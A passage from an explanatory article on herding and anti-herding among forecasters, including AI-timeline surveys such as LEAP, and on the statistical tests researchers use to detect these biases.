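Company leaders also speak to investors, customers and possible recruits, and an early date may appeal to all of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* contrasts leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 with the slower progress that most of its experts expected. If leaders do shift their dates to suit these audiences, k is negative when C is the expert consensus, but it may be positive when C is the average date given by other company leaders. The incentive alone does not show that leaders misreport, because they also see unreleased models and may honestly expect an earlier date than outsiders do.

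### Scores and rankings on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms score people on what happens. If the scoring rule is proper and a person's score depends only on their own accuracy, the predicted k is zero, leaving aside impatience. Rankings and prizes for the leaders create a contest, which makes k negative. Forecasters who mainly want to avoid coming last have the opposite incentive.

Designing a contest that always rewards honesty is hard. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) analyses a rule that rewards honesty when each forecaster treats rivals' forecasts as known. In practice, those forecasts are uncertain and tend to be related to the outcome, so honesty may no longer be the best strategy. In the paper's example, a forecaster expects her score to be multiplied by 0.6 if an event happens and by about 0.45 if it does not. If she thought the chance was 50%, her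 best report would be about 57%.

Impatience can also distort forecasts on platforms. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a milestone will arrive by 2030 and a further 10% chance that it will arrive by 2035. The platform scores the forecast as soon as the milestone arrives, or in 2035 if it has not. If the forecaster values a reward in 2030 one and a half times as much as one in 2035, the 20% chance of early arrival gets a weight of 30 instead of 20. Arrival then has a total weight of 40 and non-arrival has 70, so the forecaster does best by reporting 40/110, or about 36%, instead of their actual estimate of 30%.

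Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus. They compared 775 events that had fixed dates, such as election results, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds of event.

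Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience, but forecasters may also overestimate how quickly things change. Most events that can happen at any time before a deadline involve some change, while many fixed-date events do not. They also checked 197 events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, such as something lasting until a given date. Both impatience and overestimating change would make forecasts for these events too low, so this check cannot separate the two explanations. Only about 3% of the forecasts on events without a fixed date concerned AI.

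A scoring rule can reward early forecasts even from people who are perfectly patient. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a rule that multiplies a person's score by the share of a question's lifetime in which they took part. If a question planned for 100 days resolves after ten, someone who forecast throughout those ten days gets credit for 100% participation instead of 10%. Early success therefore counts for more, so people gain by giving high probabilities at the start.

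### Paying people to predict one another

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 any time soon. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by dividing forecasters into groups at random and rewarding them for matching another group's answers. The hope is that if the other group is trying to work out the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth too.

This works less well when people have private information. Take the researcher whose evidence points to 2027, while the common information points to 2047. Her honest forecast is 2037, but others have not seen her evidence. If their own evidence is as good as hers and they report honestly, she should expect their answers to average about 2042, so she reports that. If she expects them to make the same adjustment, she should report 2044 or 2045, and repeating this reasoning moves her answer toward 2047. The predicted k is therefore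 positive, and it is 1 in the limit. Her answer is an honest prediction of what other people will say, but readers who take it as her forecast of AI progress will miss her private evidence.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,284 people completed ten forecasting tasks. People given reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those simply asked for their views. They were slightly less accurate than people scored on real outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two scored groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. Reciprocal scoring can therefore encourage effort, but these online volunteers probably had little private evidence to hold back, and a specialist with unpublished results might behave differently.

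The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people to forecast threats to humanity and to predict other people's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors may understand opposing arguments better. But if most people gave low estimates, someone with a low estimate could predict them well just by assuming that others agreed, so skill at predicting a group is weak evidence that the group is right.

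### The LEAP scenario question

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, included an intersubjective question, which the institute will score by panel members' answers rather than by real-world outcomes. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it, and it can shorten years of research to months or less.

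The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute plans to put that choice to the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 and to reward truthful votes with an intersubjective method. If that method rewards voters for matching one another, the vote itself may understate how much they disagree.

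The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The original report, released on November 10, 2025, presented these figures as the chances of each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which could push answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author agreed, however, that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it gave the results.

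On November 20 Bouchard raised a more basic problem, which is that an expected share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 80%. The pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, distinguished three quantities that the report had confused:

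- the chance that progress will be rapid
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of the panel that will choose "rapid"

In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. This gives an overall chance of 36% that the panel chooses "rapid". For the third quantity, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it were not. The expected number is about 21, or 37% of the panel. LEAP penalises the squared error of such estimates, so 37% would be the best answer.

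Inferring the chance of rapid progress from an answer is just as uncertain. The table shows what an answer of 23% implies about that chance under different beliefs about the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 23% | 0% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original report's reading is right if panelists expect everyone to recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody to see it when it does not. Otherwise, the question can also make disagreement look smaller than it is. With the beliefs in titotal's example, a panelist who sees a 5% chance of rapid progress should answer 26%, and one who sees a 90% chance should answer 80%. The gap shrinks from 85 points to 54, although neither has copied anyone. An analyst who took the answers as probabilities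 of rapid progress could mistake the smaller gap for herding.

It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he thought it was about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. As titotal points out, the description of the scenarios runs to several pages and does not repeat the question at the end.

By December 2, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress as the best match. The institute defended asking about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and it can score forecasts against a vote. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob about his peers separates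 his own view from the panel's. But titotal replied that one number cannot separate them fully. An answer of 50% could come from someone who expects a reliable panel and sees a 50% chance of rapid progress, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel.

Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this and noted that the criticism concerned one of 18 questions. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so the 23% figure is especially likely to be quoted alone.

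Later surveys used clearer wording. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This is a real probability, although it still combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reused the three scenarios but asked how likely each was to be an expert panel's most common choice. On average, economists gave rapid progress 14% and AI experts 16%, compared with 23% in LEAP. A scenario can get 23% of the votes and still have a smaller chance of coming first, so the lower figures are consistent with the criticism. But the two surveys had different respondents, and those in the later one saw LEAP's preliminary averages, which may have drawn their answers towards LEAP's.

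## Testing for herding with forecast errors

Outsiders cannot see the honest forecast E, but once the outcome is known, they can look for signs of herding in the forecast errors. People who herd stay too close to the consensus, so the outcome tends to land beyond their forecasts, on the side away from the consensus. When people instead exaggerate their differences from the consensus, the outcome tends to fall short of their forecasts. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) turned this idea into a test for stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings.

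### Counting errors on each side of the consensus

The test compares each forecast with the consensus at the time and with the outcome. Researchers calculate the share of forecasts above the consensus that exceeded the outcome, and the share of forecasts below the consensus that fell short of it. The statistic S is the average of these two shares. Researchers exclude forecasts that exactly match the consensus or the outcome.

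Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst's honest forecast is $1.10, meaning she thinks the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower. If her judgment is sound, half of such forecasts will be too high. Knowing the consensus does not change this, because she took it into account when she chose $1.10. Likewise, half of all honest forecasts below the consensus will be too low. Both shares are one half, so S = 0.5.

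If she herds with k = 0.5, she publishes $1.05. Earnings are less likely to fall below $1.05 than below $1.10, so fewer than half of such forecasts will be too high. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten cents, 31% will be too high. If she instead anti-herds with k = −0.5, she publishes $1.15, and 69% will be too high.

The same reasoning applies below the consensus, where a herder publishes a number above E and an anti-herder publishes one below it. Herding therefore lowers both shares, which puts S below 0.5, and anti-herding raises both, which puts S above 0.5.

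S gives the direction of the bias but not its size. If honest forecasts are close to the consensus and the outcome is very uncertain, even strong exaggeration turns few forecasts from too low to too high. Let d be the standard deviation of E − C and s the standard deviation of the honest forecasts' errors. If both follow bell curves, then

S = 1/2 − arctan(kd/s)/π

An S of 0.58 could mean that k is about −0.26 if d and s are equal, or about −1.3 if d is a fifth of s.

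To judge whether S differs from 0.5 by more than chance, researchers need its standard error. If forecasts are honest and independent, each share behaves like the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses. With N1 forecasts above the consensus and N2 below it, the two shares have variances of 1/(4N1) and 1/(4N2). Averaging the shares divides the sum of these variances by four, which gives

standard error of S = √((1/16)(1/N1 + 1/N2))

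With 100 forecasts on each side, the standard error is 0.035. An S of 0.60 is then 2.8 standard errors above 0.5, and honest forecasters would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 200 samples. If the true S is only 0.55, researchers need almost 400 forecasts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level.

### Shared information and common shocks

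Ten analysts who read the same sales report may all forecast $1.10 without copying each other. A measure of how tightly forecasts cluster would suggest herding here, but the S test would not, because common information leaves each forecast equally likely to be too high or too low.

Surprises that affect all forecasts are harder to deal with, but their effects cancel out when the two shares are averaged. Suppose a recession begins after analysts have published, and 80% of all honest forecasts turn out too high. The share of forecasts above the consensus that exceed the outcome rises to 80%, and the share of those below the consensus that fall short of the outcome drops to 20%, so the average of the two is still 0.5. General optimism cancels out in the same way, and so does a difference in definitions, such as when analysts leave a one-off cost out of earnings but a database includes it.

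*Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) applied the test to 77,279 earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005. In 1998, 86.0% of forecasts above the consensus were too high, while only 18.5% of those below it were too low. Yet S was 0.523, close to the value for honest forecasts.

These figures also show why it matters to average the two sides separately. They imply that only about a quarter of that year's forecasts were above the consensus. If Naujoks and colleagues had pooled all the forecasts and calculated the share that missed in the same direction as they differed from the consensus, they would have got less than 40%, which would have looked like strong herding.

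When forecasters are biased, a common shock pulls S towards 0.5 and hides part of the bias. Suppose analysts exaggerate enough to make both shares 60%. A bad surprise equal to one standard deviation of their honest errors changes the shares to about 89% and 23%, which lowers S from 0.60 to 0.56. A surprise twice as large lowers it to 0.51. In the German sample, 1998 had the lowest S of all 12 years, and the shock may be the reason.

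Naujoks and colleagues note that if analysts always publish the last reported earnings plus a small adjustment, S will indicate herding even though the analysts are only being naive. In their sample as a whole, however, forecasts did not track past earnings more closely than future ones. S can also be misleading if companies adjust their reported earnings in response to analysts' forecasts.

### Many forecasts of the same outcome

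The standard error formula assumes that forecast errors are independent, but a surprising outcome shifts the errors of all forecasts of it in the same direction. Naujoks and colleagues, following Bernhardt and colleagues, argue that this makes the test conservative, because correlated errors make S vary less than the formula assumes. This is true if each outcome has many forecasts on both sides of the consensus, because a surprise that raises one share then lowers the other.

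The formula for the standard error of S is wrong if news has moved almost everyone to the same side of the consensus. Suppose 100 people forecast growth in each of two years. Good news puts all of them above the old consensus in the first year, and bad news puts all of them below it in the second. If they nearly agree with one another, each year's forecasts will be all too high or all too low. The 200 forecasts then provide only two independent observations, so even if everyone is honest, S will be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Its true standard error is 0.35, ten times what the formula gives for 100 forecasts on each side.

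A safer approach is to resample whole outcomes, keeping each outcome's forecasts together, and see how much S varies. This matters especially for AI, where many people often forecast the same few events.

Researchers must also use a consensus that the forecasters could have seen. Suppose 100 honest people publish at the same moment, and their errors are independent. The mean of their forecasts will be much closer to the outcome than a typical individual forecast, so nearly all the forecasts above the mean will be too high and nearly all those below it too low. S will be about 0.97, although nobody has exaggerated. The mean did not exist when the forecasters published, so they could not have used it to improve their forecasts.

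The test cannot detect herding if it compares forecasts with their own median. Half of the forecasts of each outcome are then above the consensus and half are below it. If the outcome is above the median, every forecast in the lower half is too low. If the outcome is below the median, every forecast in the upper half is too high. For each outcome, the average of the share of the lower half that is too low and the share of the upper half that is too high is therefore at least 0.5. S for the whole sample is then also at least 0.5, however strongly people herd.

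### Measuring how far forecasters move

Zitzewitz's estimate that stock analysts exaggerate by a factor of 2.4 comes from a regression, which measures the size of the bias as well as its direction. The regression relates the outcome's distance from the consensus to the forecast's distance from the consensus. Let A be the outcome and u the error of the honest forecast, which nothing the forecaster knew could have predicted. Then

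A − C = (E − C) + u

F − C = (1 − k)(E − C)

Using the second equation to replace E − C in the first gives

A − C = (F − C)/(1 − k) + u

A regression of A − C on F − C therefore has a slope of 1/(1 − k). The slope is 1 for honest forecasters, 2 when k = 0.5, and about 0.67 when k = −0.5. A slope of 2 means that outcomes are on average twice as far from the consensus as the forecasts are. A factor of 2.4 corresponds to a slope of about 0.42, so when an analyst's forecast was ten cents above the consensus, earnings were on average only about four cents above it.

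Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, derived an equivalent regression. They compared the weight that analysts give to their private information with the weight that would make their forecasts most accurate. For example, an analyst who gives 60% weight to evidence that deserves 25% overweights it by a factor of 2.4. In 1,367,599 forecasts by 5,306 US analysts, Chen and Jiang found that analysts gave their private information too much weight on average. They found consistent results with a method that counts errors, which is less sensitive to extreme values and faulty data.

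They also explain why a forecast's distance from the consensus is a poor measure of herding. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and two analysts both have private evidence that points to $1.20. The weaker analyst's evidence should get 20% weight, so her honest forecast is $1.04, but she publishes $1.06. The stronger analyst's evidence should get 60% weight, so his honest forecast is $1.12, but he publishes $1.10. He is herding and she is exaggerating, but his forecast is further from the consensus, so a study that measured only distance would misclassify both.

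### How noise imitates exaggeration

The slope's derivation assumes that every difference from the consensus comes from private information or strategy. Real forecasts also contain noise, for example from rounding or a hurried calculation. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows that noise alone makes forecasters look like anti-herders. Suppose an analyst's honest forecast is $1.05, the consensus is $1.00, and an arithmetic slip turns the forecast into $1.10. The slip moves the forecast away from the consensus and makes it more likely to be too high, as exaggeration would. Other slips move forecasts towards the consensus, but the forecasts that end up far from it are disproportionately those that noise pushed outwards.

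Let D be the variance of E − C, and V the variance of noise that is unrelated to E, to the consensus and to the outcome. If forecasters are otherwise honest, the noise adds V to the variance of F − C without helping to predict A − C. The slope becomes

D / (D + V)

If D and V are equal, the slope is 0.5. An analyst who ignored noise would conclude that k = −1, meaning that forecasters double their differences from the consensus. As noise comes to dominate, the slope approaches zero.

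Noise can also hide herding. When forecasters have both a bias and noise, the slope is

(1 − k)D / ((1 − k)²D + V)

With k = 0.3 and V = 0.21D, this comes to exactly 1. The group would pass as honest even though its members move 30% of the way to the consensus.

Clements counts as noise any difference between forecasters that does not make their forecasts more accurate. Two economists with the same data may have different beliefs about long-run growth or use different statistical models. One may also be more afraid of predicting too much growth than too little. Their forecasts will then differ in ways that the tests attribute to anti-herding, even if neither has seen the other's forecast.

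Clements also examines the mistake of using a consensus that forecasters could not have seen. In his model, the mean of forecasts made at the same time already contains all the useful information in each of them, so an individual forecast's deviation from that mean does not help predict the outcome. The slope is therefore zero even without noise, which looks like unlimited exaggeration.

### What the tests have found

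Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that US stock analysts anti-herd, and Naujoks and colleagues found the same in Germany. Later studies tested forecasts about the wider economy. *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States* (Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann, 2012) used forecasts of how many new homes builders would start. *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Broughton and Lobo, 2017) used forecasts of the purchasing managers' index, a monthly measure of US manufacturing based on a survey of companies. *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (Clements, 2015) tested forecasts of annual growth and inflation, and *Herding in the foreign exchange market* (Allayioti and Garratt) tested forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar.

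| Forecasts | Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company earnings | Bernhardt and colleagues | 4,456 companies, 1989–2001 | Anti-herding |
| German company earnings | Naujoks and colleagues | 77,279 forecasts, 1994–2005 | S = 0.583 |
| Housing starts in the current year | Pierdzioch and colleagues | Over 20,000 forecasts (including those for the next year), 1989–2009 | S = 0.585 in Canada, 0.649 in Japan, 0.600 in the US |
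| US purchasing managers' index | Broughton and Lobo | 11,842 forecasts, 1998–2014 | Anti-herding in 15 of 16 years |
| US annual growth and inflation | Clements (2015) | Calendar-year forecasts | Anti-herding, but herding at the shortest horizon |
| Exchange rates | Allayioti and Garratt | Nine currencies, up to 2024 | S above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters |

The German result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 61.7% were too high, and of those below it, 54.9% were too low. The published margin of error was calculated as if all 77,279 forecasts were independent, although they cover only about 1,800 combinations of company and year. But even if each combination counted as a single forecast, S would be almost seven standard errors above 0.5. S also exceeded 0.5 in each of the 12 years. Naujoks and colleagues built the consensus from other analysts'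 latest forecasts, all at least a day old, so analysts could have seen it.

Naujoks and colleagues take S = 0.583 to mean that analysts bias their forecasts away from the consensus 58.3% of the time. This is a misreading, because S measures how often forecasts miss in a particular direction. S would also be 0.583 if every analyst exaggerated a little every time.

The housing figures are weaker evidence. Pierdzioch and colleagues compared each forecast with the average of all forecasts from the same month, which pushes S upwards. They say they also found strong anti-herding when they used the previous month's consensus instead, but they do not give the numbers. Forecasters also answered every month about the same calendar year, so the 6,115 US forecasts for the current year cover only 21 outcomes. The published standard error of 0.006 may therefore be far too small.

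The study of the purchasing managers' index has a better design. The index comes out monthly, which gives 191 outcomes, and Broughton and Lobo compared each forecast only with the median of those already posted on Bloomberg. They also tested 158 firms individually. About 40% anti-herded, and the other 60% showed no significant bias. Some of that 60% may also anti-herd without the test detecting it, since the study included firms with as few as ten forecasts. With ten forecasts, five on each side of the consensus, S has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant.

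Clements's 2015 finding of herding at the shortest horizon is an exception, because noise pushes S upwards and so cannot explain a value below 0.5. Forecasters may really move towards the consensus when the year is nearly over and a large error would be embarrassing. Or they may just be slow to take in the latest figures, which would look the same in the data. The pattern does not appear in every dataset. Clements's 2018 paper used quarterly forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that S exceeded 0.5 for most people even when they were forecasting the current quarter.

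### Why anti-herding is so common

Forecasters may really be exaggerating, because they want publicity or are too confident in their own evidence. An award-winning analyst told Broughton and Lobo that his reasons for sending forecasts to Bloomberg were "Pride, publicity, and career advancement". Chen and Jiang found that analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast can earn their employer more in trading commissions.

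Chen and Jiang also found that analysts overweighted private information when it was more favourable than the consensus, but overweighted it less, or even underweighted it, when it was less favourable. Noise that affected all forecasts equally would not cause this difference. Analysts who want to please the companies they cover would have a reason to behave this way, and the pattern was stronger among analysts whose employers later did investment banking work for the company.

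Other findings fit noise just as well as exaggeration. In Germany, S was 0.564 for companies with up to 20 analysts and 0.610 for those with more than 45. Analysts may try harder to stand out in a larger group. The same amount of noise also has a larger effect on S in a larger group, because the consensus is better, so each analyst has less to add and honest forecasts stay closer to the consensus. Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite relationship in the United States, so neither explanation is secure.

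Weak forecasters raise the same difficulty. Chen and Jiang found that less able analysts exaggerated more, and took this as a sign that the exaggeration was strategic. Pierdzioch and colleagues found that Canadian and US forecasters with a higher S made larger errors, and Broughton and Lobo found the same for the purchasing managers' index. Exaggeration makes forecasts less accurate, but so does noise. A careless forecaster who never thinks about the consensus would have both a high S and large errors.

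Noise is an especially plausible explanation for apparent exaggeration in exchange-rate forecasts. At horizons of up to six months, more than nine in ten forecasters in Allayioti and Garratt's sample were less accurate than a forecast of no change, so the differences between their forecasts are unlikely to contain much useful private information. Allayioti and Garratt attribute these differences largely to noise and differing views. Stock analysts are a stronger case for real exaggeration, since they study individual companies and may learn things that others miss. Noise alone would produce Zitzewitz's factor of 2.4 only if its variance were 1.4 times that of the analysts' honest differences from the consensus.

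The choice of test also seems to affect whether a study finds herding. Clements's 2018 paper lists 20 earlier studies of economic and business forecasters. By his classification, six of the seven published before 2006 found some form of herding, while nine of the 13 published after 2006 found anti-herding. Many of the later studies used a test that Bernhardt and colleagues published in 2006. The studies differ in their data and definitions of herding, but a change in methods is a more likely explanation than forecasters around the world switching from herding to anti-herding.

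Forecasters can influence one another even when anti-herding is real. Cohn and Juergens found that stock analysts move towards one another's new forecasts, and that analysts with better reputations have more influence. An analyst can learn from a respected colleague, adjust her honest forecast, and then exaggerate her remaining difference from the consensus. The tests measure only the exaggeration. They also miss people who sincerely adopt the consensus, because S leaves out forecasts that match it exactly. A panel could consist mostly of such people and still have an S above 0.5 because of the few who disagree.

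Clements has a further reason to attribute apparent anti-herding in US growth and inflation forecasts to noise. In his 2018 paper, S exceeded 0.5 for 82% to 85% of inflation forecasters and 71% to 80% of growth forecasters, depending on the horizon. His regression test classified 30% to 66% of forecasters as anti-herders and at most 3% as herders. Yet many forecasters in the same survey appeared to herd when he looked at how they revised their forecasts. It would be odd for so many people to do both, but noise produces this combination.

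## Testing for herding with revisions and disagreement

Tests based on forecast errors need outcomes, and nobody will know for decades whether a forecast of 2060 was too early or too late. But researchers can see right away how people revise their forecasts and how much they disagree. Economists have used both to look for herding. They usually know the outcomes too, so they can check whether these tests agree with the ones based on errors.

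### Moving towards the consensus

Suppose a forecaster first publishes F1 and later revises it to F2, and let C be an earlier consensus. The simplest revision test is the regression

F2 − F1 = a + b(C − F1) + e

Here b is the share of the gap to the consensus that forecasters close on average, a is any general shift up or down, and e is the part of the revision that the gap does not explain. If the consensus is 2047 and a researcher moves her date from 2037 to 2040, she has closed 30% of the gap. A positive b looks like herding and a negative b looks like anti-herding. (Some papers measure the gap in the opposite direction, which reverses the sign.)

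Clements adapted this test from *Copycats and Common Swings* (Gallo, Granger and Jeon, 2002), which used a monthly survey of professional economists. Each economist could forecast a given year's economic growth up to 24 times. For the years 1993 to 1996, Gallo and colleagues modelled each new forecast as a weighted sum of the economist's own last forecast, the group's last mean and the group's last spread. If the spread is ignored and the other two weights add up to one, this is the same as the regression above, with b equal to the weight on the mean.

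The 31 British forecasters had a median weight of 0.27 on the group's mean, and the weight was significantly positive for 19 of them. In the United States, the weight was only 0.04. The model implies that a lasting rise of one percentage point in the group's mean would eventually raise an individual's forecast by only about 0.27 points, though Gallo and colleagues describe American imitation as quite strong.

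Studies of stock analysts use similar ideas. *Herding Among Security Analysts* (Welch, 2000) found that each recommendation to buy or sell a share influenced the next two analysts, and that analysts also moved towards the prevailing consensus. The consensus had no more influence when it turned out to be right, which suggests that good information was not the reason analysts followed it. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classified a revision as bold if the new forecast was above both the analyst's old forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding if it was in between. It found that bold forecasts were more accurate.

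### Why the date of the consensus matters

An honest forecaster who has seen the consensus takes it into account before publishing F1. The gap between F1 and the consensus should then not predict her next revision, so b should be zero. This does not hold if C is the mean of forecasts that other people made at the same time as F1, because she could not have seen it. When it comes out, she may learn from it and move towards it.

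Forecasts can also converge on such a mean without anyone reading it. Suppose Ann's research suggests that the economy did well last quarter, so she forecasts growth of 3% for the year, while the average forecast is 2.5%. When the government publishes last quarter's figure a month later, Ann and the other forecasters all replace their estimates for that quarter with the official number, and her half-point difference from the average disappears. In Clements's model of this situation, b is exactly 1, even though the forecasters converge because they received the same information, not because they copied each other.

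Clements therefore recommends using a lagged consensus, meaning one that was already public when the forecaster made F1.

### How honest forecasters drift back

Clements shows that noise can make honest forecasters look like herders even with a lagged consensus. Suppose an earlier survey put the date of an AI milestone at 2047. Four researchers answer a new survey in a hurry, and each gives a date five years away from what they think. In the next survey they answer carefully. None of them has changed their mind or seen anyone else's answers.

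| Researcher | Honest date | First answer | Second answer | Gap from first answer to 2047 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2042 | 2037 | 2042 | +10 | +5 |
| Bob | 2042 | 2047 | 2042 | 0 | −5 |
| Carol | 2052 | 2047 | 2052 | 0 | +5 |
| Dan | 2052 | 2057 | 2052 | −10 | −5 |

The regression gives b = 0.5, so the group appears to move halfway to the consensus. Ann and Dan were furthest from 2047 in the first survey partly because their mistakes had moved their forecasts away from it, so correcting those mistakes moved the forecasts back towards it. Bob and Carol moved away from 2047 by the same amount, but their gaps were zero, so their revisions have no effect on b. Clement and Tse's method would also classify Ann's and Dan's revisions as herding.

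In general, let D be the variance of the honest forecasts' distance from the consensus and V the variance of the noise. If the noise in the two answers is unrelated, then

b = V / (D + V)

Under the same conditions, the regression on forecast errors has a slope of D / (D + V), so the two results add up to 1. When D and V are equal, as in the example, both are 0.5. The same mistakes then make the revision test suggest that people move halfway to the consensus and the error test suggest that they double their distance from it.

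If some of the noise carries over from the first answer to the second, the formula becomes b = (1 − q)V / (D + V), where q is the correlation between the noise in the two answers. Mistakes in writing down an answer have a q of about zero, so they create a strong drift back. A constant error, such as always being ten years too pessimistic, has a q of 1 and creates no drift back.

Slow updating has a similar effect. Suppose good news moves the consensus forecast for economic growth from 2% to 3% in the spring. Erin reviews her forecast only once a year, in the autumn, so her published forecast is still 2% in the summer. When she studies the data in the autumn, she raises it to 3%, closing the whole gap without looking at anyone else's forecast. Her summer forecast was also below the consensus and probably too low, so a test based on errors would classify it as exaggeration.

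Clements also considers forecasters who each see only their own imperfect readings of the economy, never its true state. The earlier consensus averages many such readings, so it contains information that each forecaster lacks. As new readings arrive, even forecasters who ignore the consensus tend to move towards it.

He then applied the tests to US survey forecasts, which he dates from 1981 to 2013, using about 150 forecasters with at least ten forecasts each. With a lagged consensus, the revision test classified 57% to 67% of inflation forecasters and 34% to 59% of growth forecasters as herders, depending on the horizon, and at most 6% as anti-herders. Earlier tests based on errors had indicated anti-herding in the same survey. Clements concludes that the data do not support herding, because noise or imperfect information can explain both the herding and the anti-herding results.

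### Copying that revision tests miss

Clements supports this conclusion by testing whether the weights on a forecaster's own last forecast and on the consensus add up to one. Noise does not distort this test, because noise alone leaves the sum at one. The sum differed significantly from one for only 13% to 20% of forecasters. But a forecaster who deliberately moves halfway to the consensus has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which also add up to one. The test therefore misses an obvious case of copying, so its result is weak evidence that forecasters do not copy.

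This may explain an odd result in *Differing behaviours of forecasters of UK GDP growth* (Meade and Driver, 2023), which covers 77 forecasters from 1997 to 2019. The typical forecaster put a weight of 0.38 on their own previous forecast and 0.69 on the consensus. Because these weights did not sum to less than one, Meade and Driver found no convincing evidence of herding by Gallo and colleagues' criterion. Yet when they modelled revisions directly, they found a strong pull towards the consensus. Between 24 and 18 months before the official growth figure came out, the typical forecaster closed 64% of the gap between their forecast and the consensus. They closed 72% in the next six months and 98% in the six months after that.

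Meade and Driver think it is probably impossible to tell whether new information or a wish to be near the consensus pulled forecasters toward it. They used the consensus from the same time as each forecaster's earlier forecast, so some of the pull could be ordinary learning. By the last period, much of the year's economic data was also public, which would remove most of the earlier disagreements.

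They also found that, of 38 forecasters, four tended to lead the next month's consensus and two tended to follow the previous month's. One leader's forecasts for 2009 closely matched the following month's consensus. The followers may have copied others or received the same information later.

Revision tests can miss herding completely if people herd by the same amount each time. With k = 0.5, the researcher who honestly expects a milestone in 2037 reports 2042 when the consensus is 2047. If everyone else does the same, the next consensus is 2042, and her next report is halfway between that and 2037, at 2039.5. She has moved two and a half years further from 2047, so b is −0.5. She counts as an anti-herder on this test, although both times she reported a date halfway between her own expectation and the consensus. Forecasters who all take in the same news gradually would produce a similar pattern.

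If honest forecasts and the consensus stay the same, the revision test measures only the change in k:

b = (k2 − k1) / (1 − k1)

where k1 applies to the first forecast and k2 to the second. Someone who starts with an independent answer and then moves 30% of the way to the consensus has a b of 0.3, which is what the test is meant to detect. But someone who exaggerates at first, with k1 = −0.5, and later reports honestly has a b of one third. A forecaster who gives up exaggerating can therefore look like one who has started to copy.

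### Comparing disagreement with error

Another approach compares the size of forecasters' errors with how much they disagree. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, did this for forecasts of company earnings in the United States, Europe, Britain and Japan from 1987 to 2004. The typical error was three to ten times as large as the spread of the analysts' forecasts. They argue that only copying can explain this, because good information would have made the errors small, and ambiguous information should have made honest analysts disagree by about as much as they were wrong.

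This argument leaves out events that nobody could have predicted. Suppose a dozen analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share, give or take five cents. A fire then closes its main factory and earnings fall to 50 cents. The analysts are wrong by ten times their spread, even though none of them copied the others.

The comparison really measures r, the correlation between forecasters' errors. In a large group, the typical error of the average forecast divided by the spread is about

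√(r / (1 − r))

A ratio of 3 means that r is 0.9, and a ratio of 10 means that it is 0.99. With correlations this high, more analysts would add very little, but the correlations don't explain why the analysts' errors are so similar. Guedj and Bouchaud also found that, a year ahead, analysts were about as accurate as a forecast that earnings would stay the same. If many analysts started from last year's earnings, they would agree closely and miss the same surprises.

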